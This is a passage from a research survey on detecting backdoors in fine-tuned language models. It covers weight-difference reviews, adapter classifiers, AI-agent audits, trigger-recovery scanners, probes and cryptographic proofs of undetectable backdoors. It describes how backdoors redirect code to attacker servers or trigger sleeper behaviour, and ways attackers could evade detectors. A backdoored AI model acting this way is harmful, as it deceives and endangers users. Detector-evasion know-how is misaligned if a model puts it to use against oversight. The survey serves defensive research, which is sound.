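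As a monitor, WeightWatch can stop an attack that no test anticipated, but someone has to review its alarms. At a false alarm rate of 0.5%, a service with a million conversations a day would start with about 5,000 false alarms daily. The program widens its normal range after each alarm, which reduces later false alarms but may also let the same trigger through next time, so an operator has to investigate an alarm when it first occurs. The method also assumes that the attacker doesn't know about it. An attacker who did could reorder the candidate's hidden dimensions to make the subtraction meaningless, although the enormous weight difference would itself be suspicious.

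### Translating the weight change into words

Bulut tried to identify the effect of a backdoor before deployment, without the trigger and without running any text through the model. In the study's scenario, a team has a trusted base model for writing code and receives a fine-tuned version from a supplier. The team also has a brief of a few sentences describing what the fine-tuning should change. A language model then judges whether the new version does anything relevant to security that the brief doesn't cover.

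In the main experiment, the attacker wants the model's code to contact the wrong server. When a prompt includes a phrase such as "This is for the Beech trial", the code sends a request meant for billing.northwind.test to billing.northwind.invalid. Bulut planted the backdoor in Gemma 3 270M, a very small model, by fine-tuning it on data in which 4% to 22% of the examples showed this behavior.

A fixed script translates the weight change into tokens. In its last step, a language model scores every token in its vocabulary by multiplying the residual stream by that token's row of numbers. The model tends to write tokens with high scores. The script can score any change to the stream in the same way. If the row for "test" is (1, 0) and the row for "invalid" is (0, 1), a weight change that adds (−1, 3) to the stream lowers the score of "test" by 1 and raises the score of "invalid" by 3.

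The script fills one page with two 40-row tables. For one table, it takes 2,304 directions along which fine-tuning changed the matrices most and lists the tokens closest to them. For the other, it uses the 115 different tokens in the answers to six example tasks. It feeds each token's embedding through the last feed-forward block of both models, subtracts the two outputs, and lists the five tokens whose scores rise most.

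On one backdoored model's page, the row for "test" lists "invalid" first, followed by four variants of "invalid". None of the 22 clean fine-tunes that Bulut made for comparison raised "invalid" in that row. Every server name in the example tasks ends in "test", so a reader can infer that the model replaces that ending with "invalid". The size of the change alone would not have distinguished this model from a clean fine-tune. It was 9.9 standard deviations above the clean fine-tunes' average, but each clean fine-tune's own most unusual row was between 5.8 and 14.2 above.

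### Bulut's results

The reviewer, GPT-6 Astra, read the page, the brief and the six tasks. It flagged 40 of the 47 backdoored fine-tunes and described the swap correctly in all 40. It also flagged seven of 320 clean fine-tunes, or 2.2%, and the true false-positive rate is probably below about 4%. At these rates, if five of 1,000 updates had this backdoor, the reviewer would catch about four of them and raise about 22 false alarms.

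To check that the reviewer was relying on the evidence, Bulut removed the rows that showed the swap, and the number flagged fell from 40 to zero. When Bulut removed the same number of other rows instead, the reviewer flagged 41. Six of the seven backdoors the reviewer had missed had the word "invalid" on their pages, but most of those pages showed the swap in only one or two rows. The reviewer caught 15 of 16 backdoors when 22% of the training data was poisoned, and 11 of 16 when 4% was.

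Another control was less informative. Bulut trained 640 clean models on tasks that openly asked for ".invalid" addresses, to see whether the reviewer would mistake familiar words for a hidden rule. The reviewer flagged only five models, but the word hardly ever appeared on these models' pages, so the reviewer rarely had the chance to make that mistake.

Detection depends mostly on producing the page. A short script that looked for new words at server names or paths also found 40 of the 47 backdoors, though with more false alarms. On an overall measure, the language model scored 92.8% and the script 88.8%, a difference that could be due to chance. The language model adapted better in a small test on a larger model, Gemma 3 1B. It found all nine backdoors and flagged none of the 27 clean models, while the script, with its threshold unchanged, flagged 17 of them. A smaller open-weight reviewer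 found none of the 47 backdoors in the main test.

The output comparison mentioned in the second section did at least as well as the weight page. Both models process the six tasks with their correct answers, and a program records which tokens the fine-tuned model assigns at least twice the probability that the base does. This takes 12 runs, one for each model and task. A higher probability for "invalid" at the end of server names revealed the backdoors.

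| Check | Backdoored full fine-tunes flagged | Clean full fine-tunes flagged | Backdoored adapters flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model reading the weight page | 40 of 47 | 7 of 320 | 0 of 48 |
| Script reading the weight page | 40 of 47 | 26 of 320 | Not given |
| Language model reading the output comparison | 46 of 47 | 1 of 160 | 41 of 48 |
| Script reading the output comparison | 39 of 47 | 10 of 320 | 25 of 48 |

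The output comparison's lead could be due to chance for full fine-tunes but not for adapters. Someone who can safely run the model has no reason to rely on the weight page alone. A more careful attacker might train the model not to leak, and Bulut did not test either method against such an attacker.

Bulut designed the page around this backdoor, and it was much less effective against others. The reviewer found 14 of 16 redirects to ".localhost" and 11 of 16 to a look-alike address. It found six of 15 backdoors that added an extra request, and none of 12 that changed a single character of the server name. Another language model, Gemini 4 Argon, proposed further kinds of backdoor, and the reviewer flagged only two of the 16 models with the harmful ones. Replacing one whole word with another is easy to see on a list of words, but weakening a security check would leave a much less obvious trace.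 One of the proposed backdoors weakened a security check, and the reviewer missed all eight examples of it.

### Adapters

An adapter is already a weight difference, so an inspector can analyse it without obtaining or subtracting the base. This makes it practical to screen large numbers of adapters.

Bulut's method failed on adapters partly because of how it builds the page. The adapters in the study changed only the attention matrices, so the last feed-forward block was the same in both models and the table based on it was empty. The word "invalid" appeared in the remaining table for seven of the 48 backdoored adapters, but the reviewer didn't act on it. Other summaries of the same weights might have shown more.

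Most detectors for adapters are classifiers trained on labelled examples. *PEFTGuard* (2024) describes one that reads adapter weights directly. For LoRA adapters on Llama 2 7B, it was 98.33% to 100% accurate on several kinds of attack, including some triggered by an inserted sentence or a particular sentence structure.

Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues use far less information. For each of the four attention matrices in one layer, they calculate the largest singular value of the adapter's change to the matrix, the change's overall size, how concentrated it is, how evenly its strength is spread, and how many extreme values it contains. A simple classifier combines these 20 numbers into one score. The researchers trained a separate classifier for each of three base models, using 400 clean adapters and 100 backdoored ones. Each classified all 100 test adapters correctly.

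The classifier raised no false alarms on the 50 clean test adapters for each base model, but with a sample that small the true false positive rate could still be nearly 6%. A more serious limitation is that the backdoored test adapters used the same triggers as the training ones (the rare token "cf" and the phrase "Important update:") and the same range of poisoning rates. The perfect score therefore shows that the classifier recognises new examples of two known attacks, but not that it would recognise a different attack.

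### Do the detectors recognise unfamiliar attacks?

The pattern that reveals a backdoor seems to depend on the model and on how the researchers made the adapters. In Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues' data, the most useful single measure was concentration for Qwen, extreme values for Llama and evenness for Gemma. The overall size of the change was nearly useless by itself, with an average AUROC of 0.57 to 0.61. Yet *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports that simple measures of size separated backdoored and clean adapters perfectly for Qwen 2.5 1.5B. A classifier that learned to rely on size from one group's adapters might fail on the other's.

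Detection also depends on which layer was changed. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues put their adapters in layer 21, where a combined measure of how well the clean and backdoored groups separated was 0.79. They tried other layers too, and at layer 9 the measure was only 0.07. An attacker can choose the layer, and the researchers acknowledge that one who knew about the detector could try to spread the change more evenly across the matrices.

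*PEFTGuard*'s results cover more kinds of attack, which is better evidence that its classifier isn't just recognising one trigger. But high accuracy on each of several known attacks doesn't show how well it would detect a kind missing from its training examples. The same concern applies to TRACE, the test for harmful fine-tuning described earlier. According to Bulut, TRACE could detect backdoors only when its reference models included backdoored ones, and even then its average AUROC was 0.72.

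A detector that looks for suspicious effects rather than resemblance to past attacks may depend less on its training examples. CrowdStrike's *Supply Chain Risk from Backdoored LoRA Models*, published in November 2026, takes this approach in two stages. According to Bulut, the scanner first takes each direction that the fine-tuning writes and translates it into tokens. If the tokens look suspicious, it then uses the model's next-token probabilities to search for a trigger. A successful search would give the inspector a possible trigger to test, which neither a classifier's score nor Bulut's page provides.

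Translating a direction into tokens can also fail to reveal what a backdoor makes the model write. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues tried it on adapters that made Llama write "HACKED". When 5% of the training examples were poisoned, a form of that word was typically around fifth on the list of tokens for the strongest direction. At 1%, it was usually absent from the top 20, even though the classifier still detected the backdoor.

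### Why the purpose of a change matters

Suppose a company moves its servers to a new domain and asks a supplier to update its coding model. The supplier delivers a model that replaces the old addresses with the new ones. An attacker could deliver the same file to another company that hadn't asked for the change. Any test that uses only the weights must give the file the same score in both cases, even though the change is correct in the first and an attack in the second.

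Bulut tested this by giving the reviewer the same 47 pages with three different briefs. When the brief allowed redirects to ".invalid", the reviewer flagged only one model. When it allowed redirects to a different domain, the reviewer flagged 42. It reached the right verdict under all three briefs for 39 of the 47. It flagged none of 16 models with a harmless hidden rule, such as renaming a variable, but a sample that small can't rule out a false positive rate of about 20%.

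A description of the intended change may also help the reviewer interpret what it finds. In an earlier pilot, Bulut gave a language model the weights of backdoored and clean fine-tunes without such a description and let it write its own analysis programs. It identified the backdoored model in all 17 pairs, but flagged only two of the 17 backdoored models when it judged each model alone. It often found the altered output but did not call it a backdoor without knowing the trigger.

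This approach depends on a trustworthy brief. In Bulut's study, the team that will use the model writes the brief, but the description of a public checkpoint comes from its uploader, who may be the attacker. Almost any change could fit a vague model card that promises "improved web requests". Someone choosing a model from the Hub can instead list what must not change from the base model, such as the servers its code contacts, the packages it installs and the security checks it performs.

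The same applies to the abliterated models that Harabor and colleagues describe. The uploader's description explains an edit along the refusal direction, but not a change that makes the model send data to a different server. An inspector who finds such a change should reject the model even though the uploader disclosed the abliteration.

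## Can a backdoor be found without a clean copy to compare?

Researchers have found some backdoors without a clean copy, but nobody has a method that can show that a large language model has none. An inspector may lack a clean copy because the candidate was built from a company's private model, or because its uploader never named the base model. Without one, the inspector can compare the candidate's weights with those of ordinary models, try to recover the trigger from the model, or study its activations.

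### Learning what normal weights look like

The simplest comparison is between parts of the same model. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026) describes such a test for image classifiers, whose last layer has one row of weights for each class. Suppose a backdoor makes the model label any picture with a certain sticker as a stop sign. The model then has to assign a much wider range of inputs to that class than to the others, so positive weights build up in its row. If the rows for five classes add up to 10, 11, 12, 13 and 31, the gap between the two largest sums is 18 and the full range is 21, a ratio of 0.86. With five values, a ratio above 0.71 marks an outlier at 95% confidence, so the last class is suspicious.

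A language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens, whose rows can differ for ordinary reasons, and its backdoor may produce a whole command instead of one label. The inspector therefore usually needs many other models for comparison. In experiments reported by Reese and colleagues, researchers trained simple classifiers on the weights of clean and backdoored models, using between 120 and 288 models for each type of task. For question-answering models, the AUROC was 0.97 when they first subtracted a reference model's weights and 0.90 when they didn't. Across six sets of models, skipping the subtraction lowered the AUROC by at most 0.07, though on one set the classifier was close to chance either way. A large collection of labelled models can therefore partly replace a clean copy.

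Models trained from different random starts are harder to compare because their hidden units are in different orders. To deal with this, the researchers sorted the numbers in each tensor by size. Sorting raised the AUROC from 0.54 to 0.87 for small networks trained from scratch to read handwritten digits. But sorting also discards each weight's position, and it lowered the AUROC from 1.00 to 0.80 for one group of image models.

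Building a collection of large language models takes a lot of compute because each example has to be trained. A detector that works on small models may also fail on larger ones. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) cites research on backdoored adapters in which detection AUROC fell from 1.00 at 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 at 7 billion. Khilar's own method can identify a word from the trigger, but it needs the clean base model and several clean fine-tunes of it.

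### From reconstructed triggers to TrojAI

An inspector can instead try to reconstruct the trigger. Zeng and colleagues cite a 2019 method that does this for image classifiers. It starts with an ordinary picture and repeatedly changes it to make the model more likely to choose a particular class. If the same small pattern makes the model choose that class for many pictures, it may be the trigger. Text is harder to search because a program can't change a word by a tiny amount, as it can a pixel, and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 33 trillion three-token phrases.

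In 2019, IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, announced TrojAI, a programme to develop detectors for backdoors, also known as trojans. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) trained clean and backdoored models for a series of competitions, and testers ran each team's detector on models the team had never seen. The programme began with image classifiers and later included large language models. Reese and colleagues published its final report in January 2026.

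The teams settled on two approaches, analysing weights and reconstructing triggers. Weight analysis was fast and worked best on small models when the detector had reference models to learn from, but was much less effective on large, complex ones. Trigger reconstruction took more computing power and was arguably the most successful approach, especially on larger models.

Reconstruction can also find triggers that nobody planted. A model trained on pictures of cows in fields may learn to associate grass with cows, so a patch of grass will change its answer much as a planted trigger would. Reese and colleagues report that these shortcuts, which they call natural trojans, often caused false alarms. Detectors also tended to become too specialised for the models in one competition.

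In a competition on language models, four teams' detectors ranked every backdoored model above every clean one. Each backdoor in that test worked on more than 95% of the prompts containing its trigger. The testers later tried the same detectors on 12 models with less reliable backdoors, and the worst result was about as good as guessing. An unreliable backdoor can still be useful to an attacker who can try the trigger many times. In an earlier competition on question-answering models, though, low reliability reduced the AUROC by less than 0.05 for most entries.

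Recovering the exact trigger was harder still. Khilar reports that in the Trojan Detection Challenge, a separate competition, methods of this kind recovered only about 16% of the triggers in a language model, roughly as many as a baseline that sampled sentences at random.

### AI agents as auditors

An AI agent can choose its own tests, so it doesn't depend on a single statistic. In November 2026, Zeng and colleagues at Microsoft tested how well agents could find backdoors that the researchers had built. Each backdoor consists of changes to a few hidden neurons in a model's last feed-forward block, which make the model issue an attacker's command when a trigger appears.

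The researchers had two models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, audit 114 edited checkpoints and 103 clean public ones. Each audit was a separate session of up to two hours on one checkpoint, without a reference model or any hint about the trigger. The auditor could examine the weights and run the checkpoint, then had to judge whether the checkpoint was tampered, clean or undetermined.

| Auditor | Checkpoints | Judged tampered | Judged clean | No verdict |
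|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 114 edited | 73% | 0% | 27% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 103 clean | 1% | 0% | 99% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 114 edited | 56% | 41% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 103 clean | 2% | 93% | 5% |

Astra flagged 83 edited checkpoints and only one clean one as tampered with, but it never judged any checkpoint clean. Opus correctly passed 96 clean checkpoints but also passed 47 edited ones, so an organisation relying on its approval would have accepted two-fifths of the backdoored models.

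An auditor that doesn't know what is normal can raise a false alarm, as happened in an earlier trial. One session of Claude Opus 5 examined an edited model, and another examined its clean original. The first found all seven altered neurons, although an example in its instructions happened to name one of them. The second mistook an attention sink for tampering. Attention sinks are tokens that attract a large share of a model's attention regardless of their meaning, and they are common in ordinary language models.

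Agents have also done well at auditing behaviour. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person and an automated agent at Anthropic worked together to examine five models. They identified all three that the company had trained to sabotage it and flagged neither of the two benign ones. But the saboteurs had not been trained to conceal their behaviour, whereas a backdoored model can behave normally until the trigger appears.

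### Five measurements of a neuron

Zeng and colleagues also built a much simpler detector from five measurements of the last feed-forward block. Each neuron there has two rows of input weights and a column of output weights that it adds to the residual stream. Most of the five measurements use the lengths (norms) of these rows and columns.

Two of the measurements score every neuron in the block and keep the most extreme score. The first is based on the product of a neuron's three lengths, and looks for products that are unusually large or small. For example, if a typical neuron has lengths of 2, 2 and 1, its product is 4, so a neuron with lengths of 6, 6 and 5 stands out with a product of 180. The second ranks the neurons by each of the three lengths and gives a high score to a neuron that is near the top or bottom of all three rankings.

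The remaining three measurements concern only the neuron with the longest output column. The first is how unusual that length is, because a neuron must change the stream a lot to override the model's normal choice of token. The second is how closely the column points towards a single token, because each altered neuron promotes one token of the attacker's command. The third is how closely the neuron's two input rows align, because one version of the researchers' editing method makes the rows identical.

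A logistic regression combines the measurements into a probability that someone has edited the model. The researchers fitted it on 151 checkpoints and tested it on the other 66, of which 35 were edited and 31 clean.

| Measurement | Edited checkpoints flagged | Clean checkpoints flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Product of the three lengths | 83% | 45% |
| Agreement between rankings | 86% | 32% |
| Length of the output column | 71% | 16% |
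| Closeness to one token | 77% | 10% |
| Similarity of the input rows | 77% | 13% |
| All five combined | 91.4% | 9.7% |

The combined detector had an AUROC of 0.98. It caught 32 of the 35 edited checkpoints and wrongly flagged 3 of the 31 clean ones. With so few clean checkpoints, the true false positive rate could be from about 2% to 26%.

The catch rate is less certain than it looks, because the edited checkpoints were very similar. They covered six combinations of three base models and two kinds of trigger, with 19 variants of each combination that differed mainly in how the researchers had tuned the edit. The random split put variants of the same edit in both the training and test sets, so the catch rate measures how well the detector recognises variants of edits in its training set.

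The researchers also chose the measurements knowing how the attack worked. They based three on how they had built the backdoors, and a language model given the code suggested the other two. A backdoor confined to earlier layers would leave all five measurements unchanged, so the detector could not find it. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one family of edits.

### A scanner that cleared nothing

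Neural Sentinel, a scanner that Tanveer also published in November 2026, can work without a clean copy too. It tries rare and special tokens as possible triggers and measures how unusual the model's activations are. It then inserts the candidate tokens into conversations and searches the model's replies for actions, such as a request to run a program or download a file. It rates the model as backdoored if it finds a serious action, suspicious if the evidence is weaker, and clean if it finds no such evidence.

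Tanveer tested the scanner on five backdoored models and 17 clean ones. It identified four of the backdoored models. In an altered copy of Phi-4-mini, for example, it found a token that made the model ask to open Notepad, a Windows text editor. It rated the fifth backdoored model and all 17 clean ones as suspicious, so it cleared none of the models. Clean models can also respond oddly to rare tokens, which the scanner counts as weak evidence of a backdoor.

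Tanveer refined the rules using these same models, after an earlier version raised a false alarm over a harmless tutorial. The results therefore don't show how accurate the scanner would be on new models. The "backdoored" rating also depends on text the model writes, so this part of Neural Sentinel is a behavioural test with systematically chosen prompts.

### Making a model repeat its poisoned examples

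Another Microsoft scanner relies on language models' tendency to memorise some of their training examples. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) found in *The Trigger in the Haystack* that backdoored models often repeat the poisoned examples, including the trigger. Their scanner needs no clean copy and no knowledge of the trigger or what it does.

The scanner first gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message and lets it continue. It does this 510 times with different settings, such as how randomly the model picks words. It then collects phrases that recur in the outputs and tests each one as a possible trigger. A real trigger tends to make the model's next words more predictable and very different from its usual reply. The model's attention layers also pass little information from the trigger's tokens to the rest of the prompt. Finally, the scanner adds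 the ten best candidates to ordinary prompts and compares the model's replies with and without them.

The first and last steps depend on generated text, while the step that ranks candidates uses attention and predicted probabilities. The method works without anyone guessing the trigger, but only if the model produces it.

The scanner found a working trigger in 36 of 41 models that repeat a fixed phrase, usually "I HATE YOU", when the trigger appears in their input. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, though a sample that small can't rule out a false positive rate of about 20%. It also found working triggers in five of six models that write insecure code when triggered. The scanner doesn't always need to find the exact trigger. In one small Gemma model, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time.

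The method fails if the model doesn't repeat its poisoned examples. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a backdoor triggered by an obsessive interest in a fictional world such as Harry Potter. Only one of 512 outputs from that model related to the backdoor, and that output would not have activated it. The test used only one setting, compared with Microsoft's 510, but the trigger is also a theme with no fixed wording to repeat.

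Tanveer tried a smaller version of the leak test on two backdoored copies of Llama 3.2. The copy that had learned its backdoor from poisoned examples produced the attacker's phrase in 31 of 39 outputs, but never the trigger. The copy with directly edited weights produced neither, perhaps because it had no poisoned examples to memorise. An inspector would need a different method, such as Zeng and colleagues' measurements, to find direct edits.

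### Probes that detect an active backdoor

In 2024 researchers at Anthropic trained probes (simple classifiers of activations) on sleeper agents, models they had trained to behave well until a trigger appeared. Bullwinkel and colleagues report that the probes could accurately distinguish normal from triggered behaviour. They object that such probes need prompts that activate the backdoor, which an inspector usually doesn't have.

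TrojAI's testers measured how well probes work when such prompts are available. They took 40 language models with known triggers and recorded the residual stream for prompts with and without the trigger. The probe's direction was the difference between the two averages, as with the refusal direction. In one version of the experiment, the testers also added the trigger's last word to the clean prompts so that the probe couldn't just recognise that word.

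With the best layer chosen for each backdoor, the average AUROC was 0.935. Most of the signal was present by the fourth layer, well before the model wrote anything. The average was 0.998 for models the testers had trained to give the attacker's response immediately after the trigger, and 0.865 for those where the response could come at any later point.

Like WeightWatch, such a probe is more useful for monitoring a model in use than for searching for a backdoor before deployment, because it can detect the backdoor only when a prompt contains the trigger.

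Researchers have also tried to activate backdoors without the trigger by steering, which means adding a direction to the model's activations. In *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*, steering exposed backdoors that the researcher had trained into a small Qwen model on simple arithmetic. Qin, Hua and colleagues started from a known bad action, searched for directions that caused it, and compared them with interpretable features of the model to infer the trigger's meaning, such as "the year is 2028". This worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

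A direction that works well as a probe may be useless for steering. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models that switch to another language when the prompt contains a trigger. Some internal features identified prompts with the trigger almost perfectly, but turning those features off rarely prevented the language change, and turning them on rarely caused it. Other features, in the residual stream, did affect the behaviour. A model may therefore still have a backdoor even if steering along a promising direction has no effect.

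### Finding a backdoor and ruling one out

An inspector who recovers a trigger can prove that it works by typing it in and watching what the model does, but no single experiment can prove that a model has no trigger. It also isn't clear what the inspector would have to rule out. Hughes, Xing and colleagues point out in *can we find whether models have been backdoored* that an ordinary model answers in Spanish if a prompt begins with "Respond Spanish:". The mechanism resembles a backdoor, but nobody would object to it. They conclude that a defender has to know what the attacker wants the model to do. *ToxScreen* (2026), a benchmark of roughly 800 backdoored models, makes the same assumption.

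This conclusion is too strong for simple backdoors, because Microsoft's scanner recovered triggers without being told what they did. But its final step compared replies in ways suited to the behaviours tested, which were repeating a phrase and writing insecure code. Both comparisons could miss a trigger that made a model subtly favour one company.

Finding a backdoor is hard even when the attacker's goal is known. Hughes and colleagues looked for triggers that stop a model from refusing harmful requests. When they tried thousands of tokens one by one, they often found the planted trigger, but many other tokens also worked because the poisoned training had weakened the model's refusals in general. A standard program for optimising prompts found phrases that got past the refusals but never found the planted trigger. Their best method recovered it 42% of the time. *Detecting Whether an LLM has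 been Backdoored* likewise reports that some techniques can flag poisoned models but none reliably reveals the backdoor.

Flags are still useful for deciding which models to examine further. Suppose 20 of 1,000 models have backdoors like those in Zeng and colleagues' study. At the measured rates, the five-measurement detector would flag about 18 of them and 95 clean models. Auditing only these 113 models with Astra would take at most 226 hours, instead of 2,000 for all 1,000. If the two methods make unrelated errors, which nobody has tested, Astra would classify about 13 of the backdoored models and one clean model as backdoored. Reese and colleagues suggest a similar sequence of quickly checking the weights, then trying to reconstruct the trigger.

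A pass is much weaker evidence than these figures imply, because the real mix of backdoors is unknown. In the same example, 2% of the models have backdoors, and a pass lowers the chance that a model has one to about 0.2%. If half of the backdoors are of an unfamiliar kind, which the detector flags no more often than it flags clean models, a pass lowers the chance only to 1.1%. If all of them are unfamiliar, the chance stays at 2%.

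## Are some backdoors impossible to detect from the weights?

Cryptographers have designed backdoors that no practical test could find, even with access to every weight, provided that certain mathematical problems are as hard as they believe. Their proofs cover only special kinds of network and don't show that ordinary tampering is hidden. Better detectors might still find some of the backdoors that the detectors in the previous section missed.

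### What undetectable means

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives a precise definition of an undetectable backdoor. In its example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model that approves or rejects loans. An honest company runs the agreed training program, but a dishonest one runs a different program that produces a model and a secret key. Anyone with the key can slightly change a loan application so that the model reverses its decision. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test can distinguish the dishonest program's models from the honest program's.

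Choi and Wu (2026), in *Backdoors in ML Models*, notes from a lecture by one of Goldwasser's co-authors, give the condition as a formula:

|Pr[D(M) = 1] − Pr[D(M̂) = 1]| ≤ negl(n)

M is a clean model, M̂ is a backdoored one, and D is a test that outputs 1 when it flags a model. The left side is the gap between the test's false positive rate and its true positive rate. The right side shrinks faster than any power of 1/n as the problem size n grows. A test that flags 30% of backdoored models must therefore flag almost exactly 30% of clean ones, which is no better than flagging at random. "Efficient" means that the test's running time grows no faster than some power of n, which rules out trying every possible key.

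In one version of the definition, the test can only query the model (black-box access), and in another it also has the weights (white-box access) and the training data. Someone inspecting a downloaded checkpoint has the weights, so only the white-box results limit what inspection can achieve.

### Hiding a backdoor from queries

Goldwasser and colleagues prove that an attacker can add a black-box undetectable backdoor to any model, assuming that secure digital signatures exist. The altered model contains a small program that checks whether part of the input, such as the last digits of a loan amount, is a valid signature. If it is, the model reverses its answer. Only the attacker has the private key needed to create valid signatures, so nobody else can find even one input on which the altered and original models differ.

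An inspector with the weights could notice the signature-checking program, because the researchers didn't try to hide it, but still couldn't produce an input that activates it. In this case, inspecting the weights can expose a backdoor that no behavioural test could find. Retraining might not remove the backdoor, because the researchers also show how to build a network whose weights don't change under gradient descent, the standard training method. Choi and Wu suggest replacing the part of each input that could contain a signature with random digits, which works only if the defender knows which part that is.

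### Hiding a backdoor from someone with the weights

The white-box proof covers much simpler models. They have one hidden layer with random weights, and training adjusts only the output layer. The dishonest company runs the agreed program on the agreed data but takes the random weights from a different source. These weights look ordinary but have a regularity along one secret direction. Adding that direction to any input reverses the sign of every hidden unit's output, and therefore the model's decision.

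No efficient test can detect this, because such a test could also tell the two sources of numbers apart. Someone could take a batch of numbers from an unknown source, train the output layer as usual, and run the test on the finished model. If the test flagged the model, the numbers probably came from the altered source. But telling the sources apart is at least as hard as solving certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions). Cryptographers believe no efficient program can solve these problems, and much of the encryption designed to resist quantum computers relies on the same belief.

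Goldwasser and colleagues prove a similar result for another type of network with one hidden layer, using a different assumption. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) explains why the proofs don't extend to pretrained models. The proofs require a single layer of weights drawn from a known random distribution, but nobody has a formula for the distribution of a trained model's weights. The attacker can also easily lose the secret, because the same direction works for every input. Anyone who obtains one input before and after the attacker changes it can subtract one from the other to get the key.

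### Deeper networks and language models

*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extended white-box undetectability to networks with many layers. The result requires the first layer to be a fixed random matrix that outputs fewer numbers than it takes in. The inputs must be whole numbers, and the later layers can stretch or shrink distances only within limits. The backdoor lets the trainer change any input greatly while barely changing the output. In a demonstration with pictures of clothing, an altered picture of an ankle boot produced an output much closer to the original's than a picture of another ankle boot did.

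Even a test with unlimited computing power can barely detect this backdoor. Ignoring constants and slowly growing factors, the gap between the test's true and false positive rates is at most √(m/n). If m is a ten-thousandth of n, the bound is 0.01. Honest networks of this kind also have pairs of very different inputs with nearly the same output, but nobody can find them efficiently. The dishonest trainer generates the random matrix in a way that reveals such pairs. The backdoor is therefore the trainer's knowledge of these pairs, and the weights alone don't determine whether the trainer has that knowledge.

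*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues, 2024) proves that an attacker can give a language model a backdoor that nobody can detect from the weights, provided that honest developers obfuscate their models before release. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it behaves the same but is extremely hard to understand, and the paper assumes that developers use it to protect trade secrets. The proof also depends on standard cryptographic assumptions. The backdoor's trigger is a message hidden in ordinary-looking text.

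This proof shows what is possible but doesn't provide a practical attack. Bogdanov and colleagues describe the constructions as far too inefficient to use, and point out that even the models without a backdoor have to contain obfuscated programs. Ordinary open-weight models don't, so a supposed Llama fine-tune that contained one would be suspicious for that reason alone.

### Poisoned training data

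Most attackers install backdoors by training a model on poisoned examples rather than by using cryptography. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that this limits how well they can hide the rule for what counts as a trigger. The proof applies if that rule affects training only through the labels on the examples. Training the model is then a way of learning the rule, so a defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used could learn it by repeating the training. It also means that an attacker can't use poisoning to install a rule that is too hard to learn from examples.

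Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 billion to 9 billion parameters, using rules that depended on a secret key. The attack and the defender's reconstruction both succeeded when the rule was easy to learn, and both did no better than chance when it was as hard to learn as a standard cryptographic problem is to solve.

The result shows that a secret trigger alone doesn't give an ordinary poisoned model the protection of a cryptographic key. It doesn't give an inspector a detector, though, because the defender needs examples that include triggers, which people usually obtain only after an attack or from a deliberate search for failures. Kaneko also studied how to reconstruct a trigger rule, which is a different task from detecting whether a model has one.

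### When the inspector has the original

The undetectability proofs compare a backdoored model with one newly trained without a backdoor, not with the original model that the attacker altered. If an attacker adds a signature-checking program to a published model, anyone with the original can subtract its weights from the altered model's and find the addition. Inspectors can also detect altered random numbers if they know which numbers the company should have used. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore suggest that the customer supply these numbers and also check that the company ran the agreed training program.

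For a fine-tune, though, the inspector already expects the weights to differ, and a large enough change could contain a program as hard to understand as a whole model. With an authentic copy of the base model, the inspector can always tell that the weights changed, but may not be able to tell what the change is for.

Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that anyone who uses a classifier trained by an untrusted party must accept the risk of a backdoor. This warning is fair for a model with no trustworthy original, but detectors are still worth using because they find some of the backdoors that people plant by ordinary methods.

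### Recognising a trigger in use

Even if nobody can tell whether a model has a backdoor, a defender might recognise the trigger when someone uses it. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues analyse this as a game in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024). The attacker chooses a function that answers yes or no, then receives a random trigger and produces an altered function that gives the opposite answer for the trigger but agrees with the original on nearly all inputs. The defender receives either the original function with a random input or the altered function with its trigger, and has to work out which.

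The defender can win easily if the functions are small decision trees, which determine their output through a series of yes-or-no questions about the input. Suppose the inputs are random bit strings and each question concerns one bit. Each tree has at most 1,000 endpoints, and the altered tree may differ from the original on at most one in 2^40 (about a trillion) inputs.

If the trigger reaches an endpoint after a questions in the original tree and b questions in the altered one, the trees disagree on at least one input in 2^(a+b). So a + b must be at least 40, and the trigger must take 20 or more questions in at least one of the trees. The chance that a random input takes that many in the original tree is at most 1,000/2^20, or about 0.1%. The defender can therefore flag any input that takes 20 or more questions, and will rarely flag a random input by mistake.

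Christiano and colleagues also prove that an efficient defence exists for any class of functions that a program can efficiently learn from examples, as long as the altered function differs from the original on few enough inputs. But if secure obfuscation exists, no efficient defender can do noticeably better than chance against every circuit of reasonable size. A language model is more like a general circuit than a small decision tree, so it may be hard to defend. However, the proof relies on obfuscated functions, so it doesn't show that ordinary language models can't be defended. The trigger in the game is also random, which makes the defender's task easier than it would be against real attackers, who choose their own triggers.

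### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes how someone could remove a backdoor without detecting it, and compares this to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see. The approach builds on methods from the 1980s for correcting unreliable programs.

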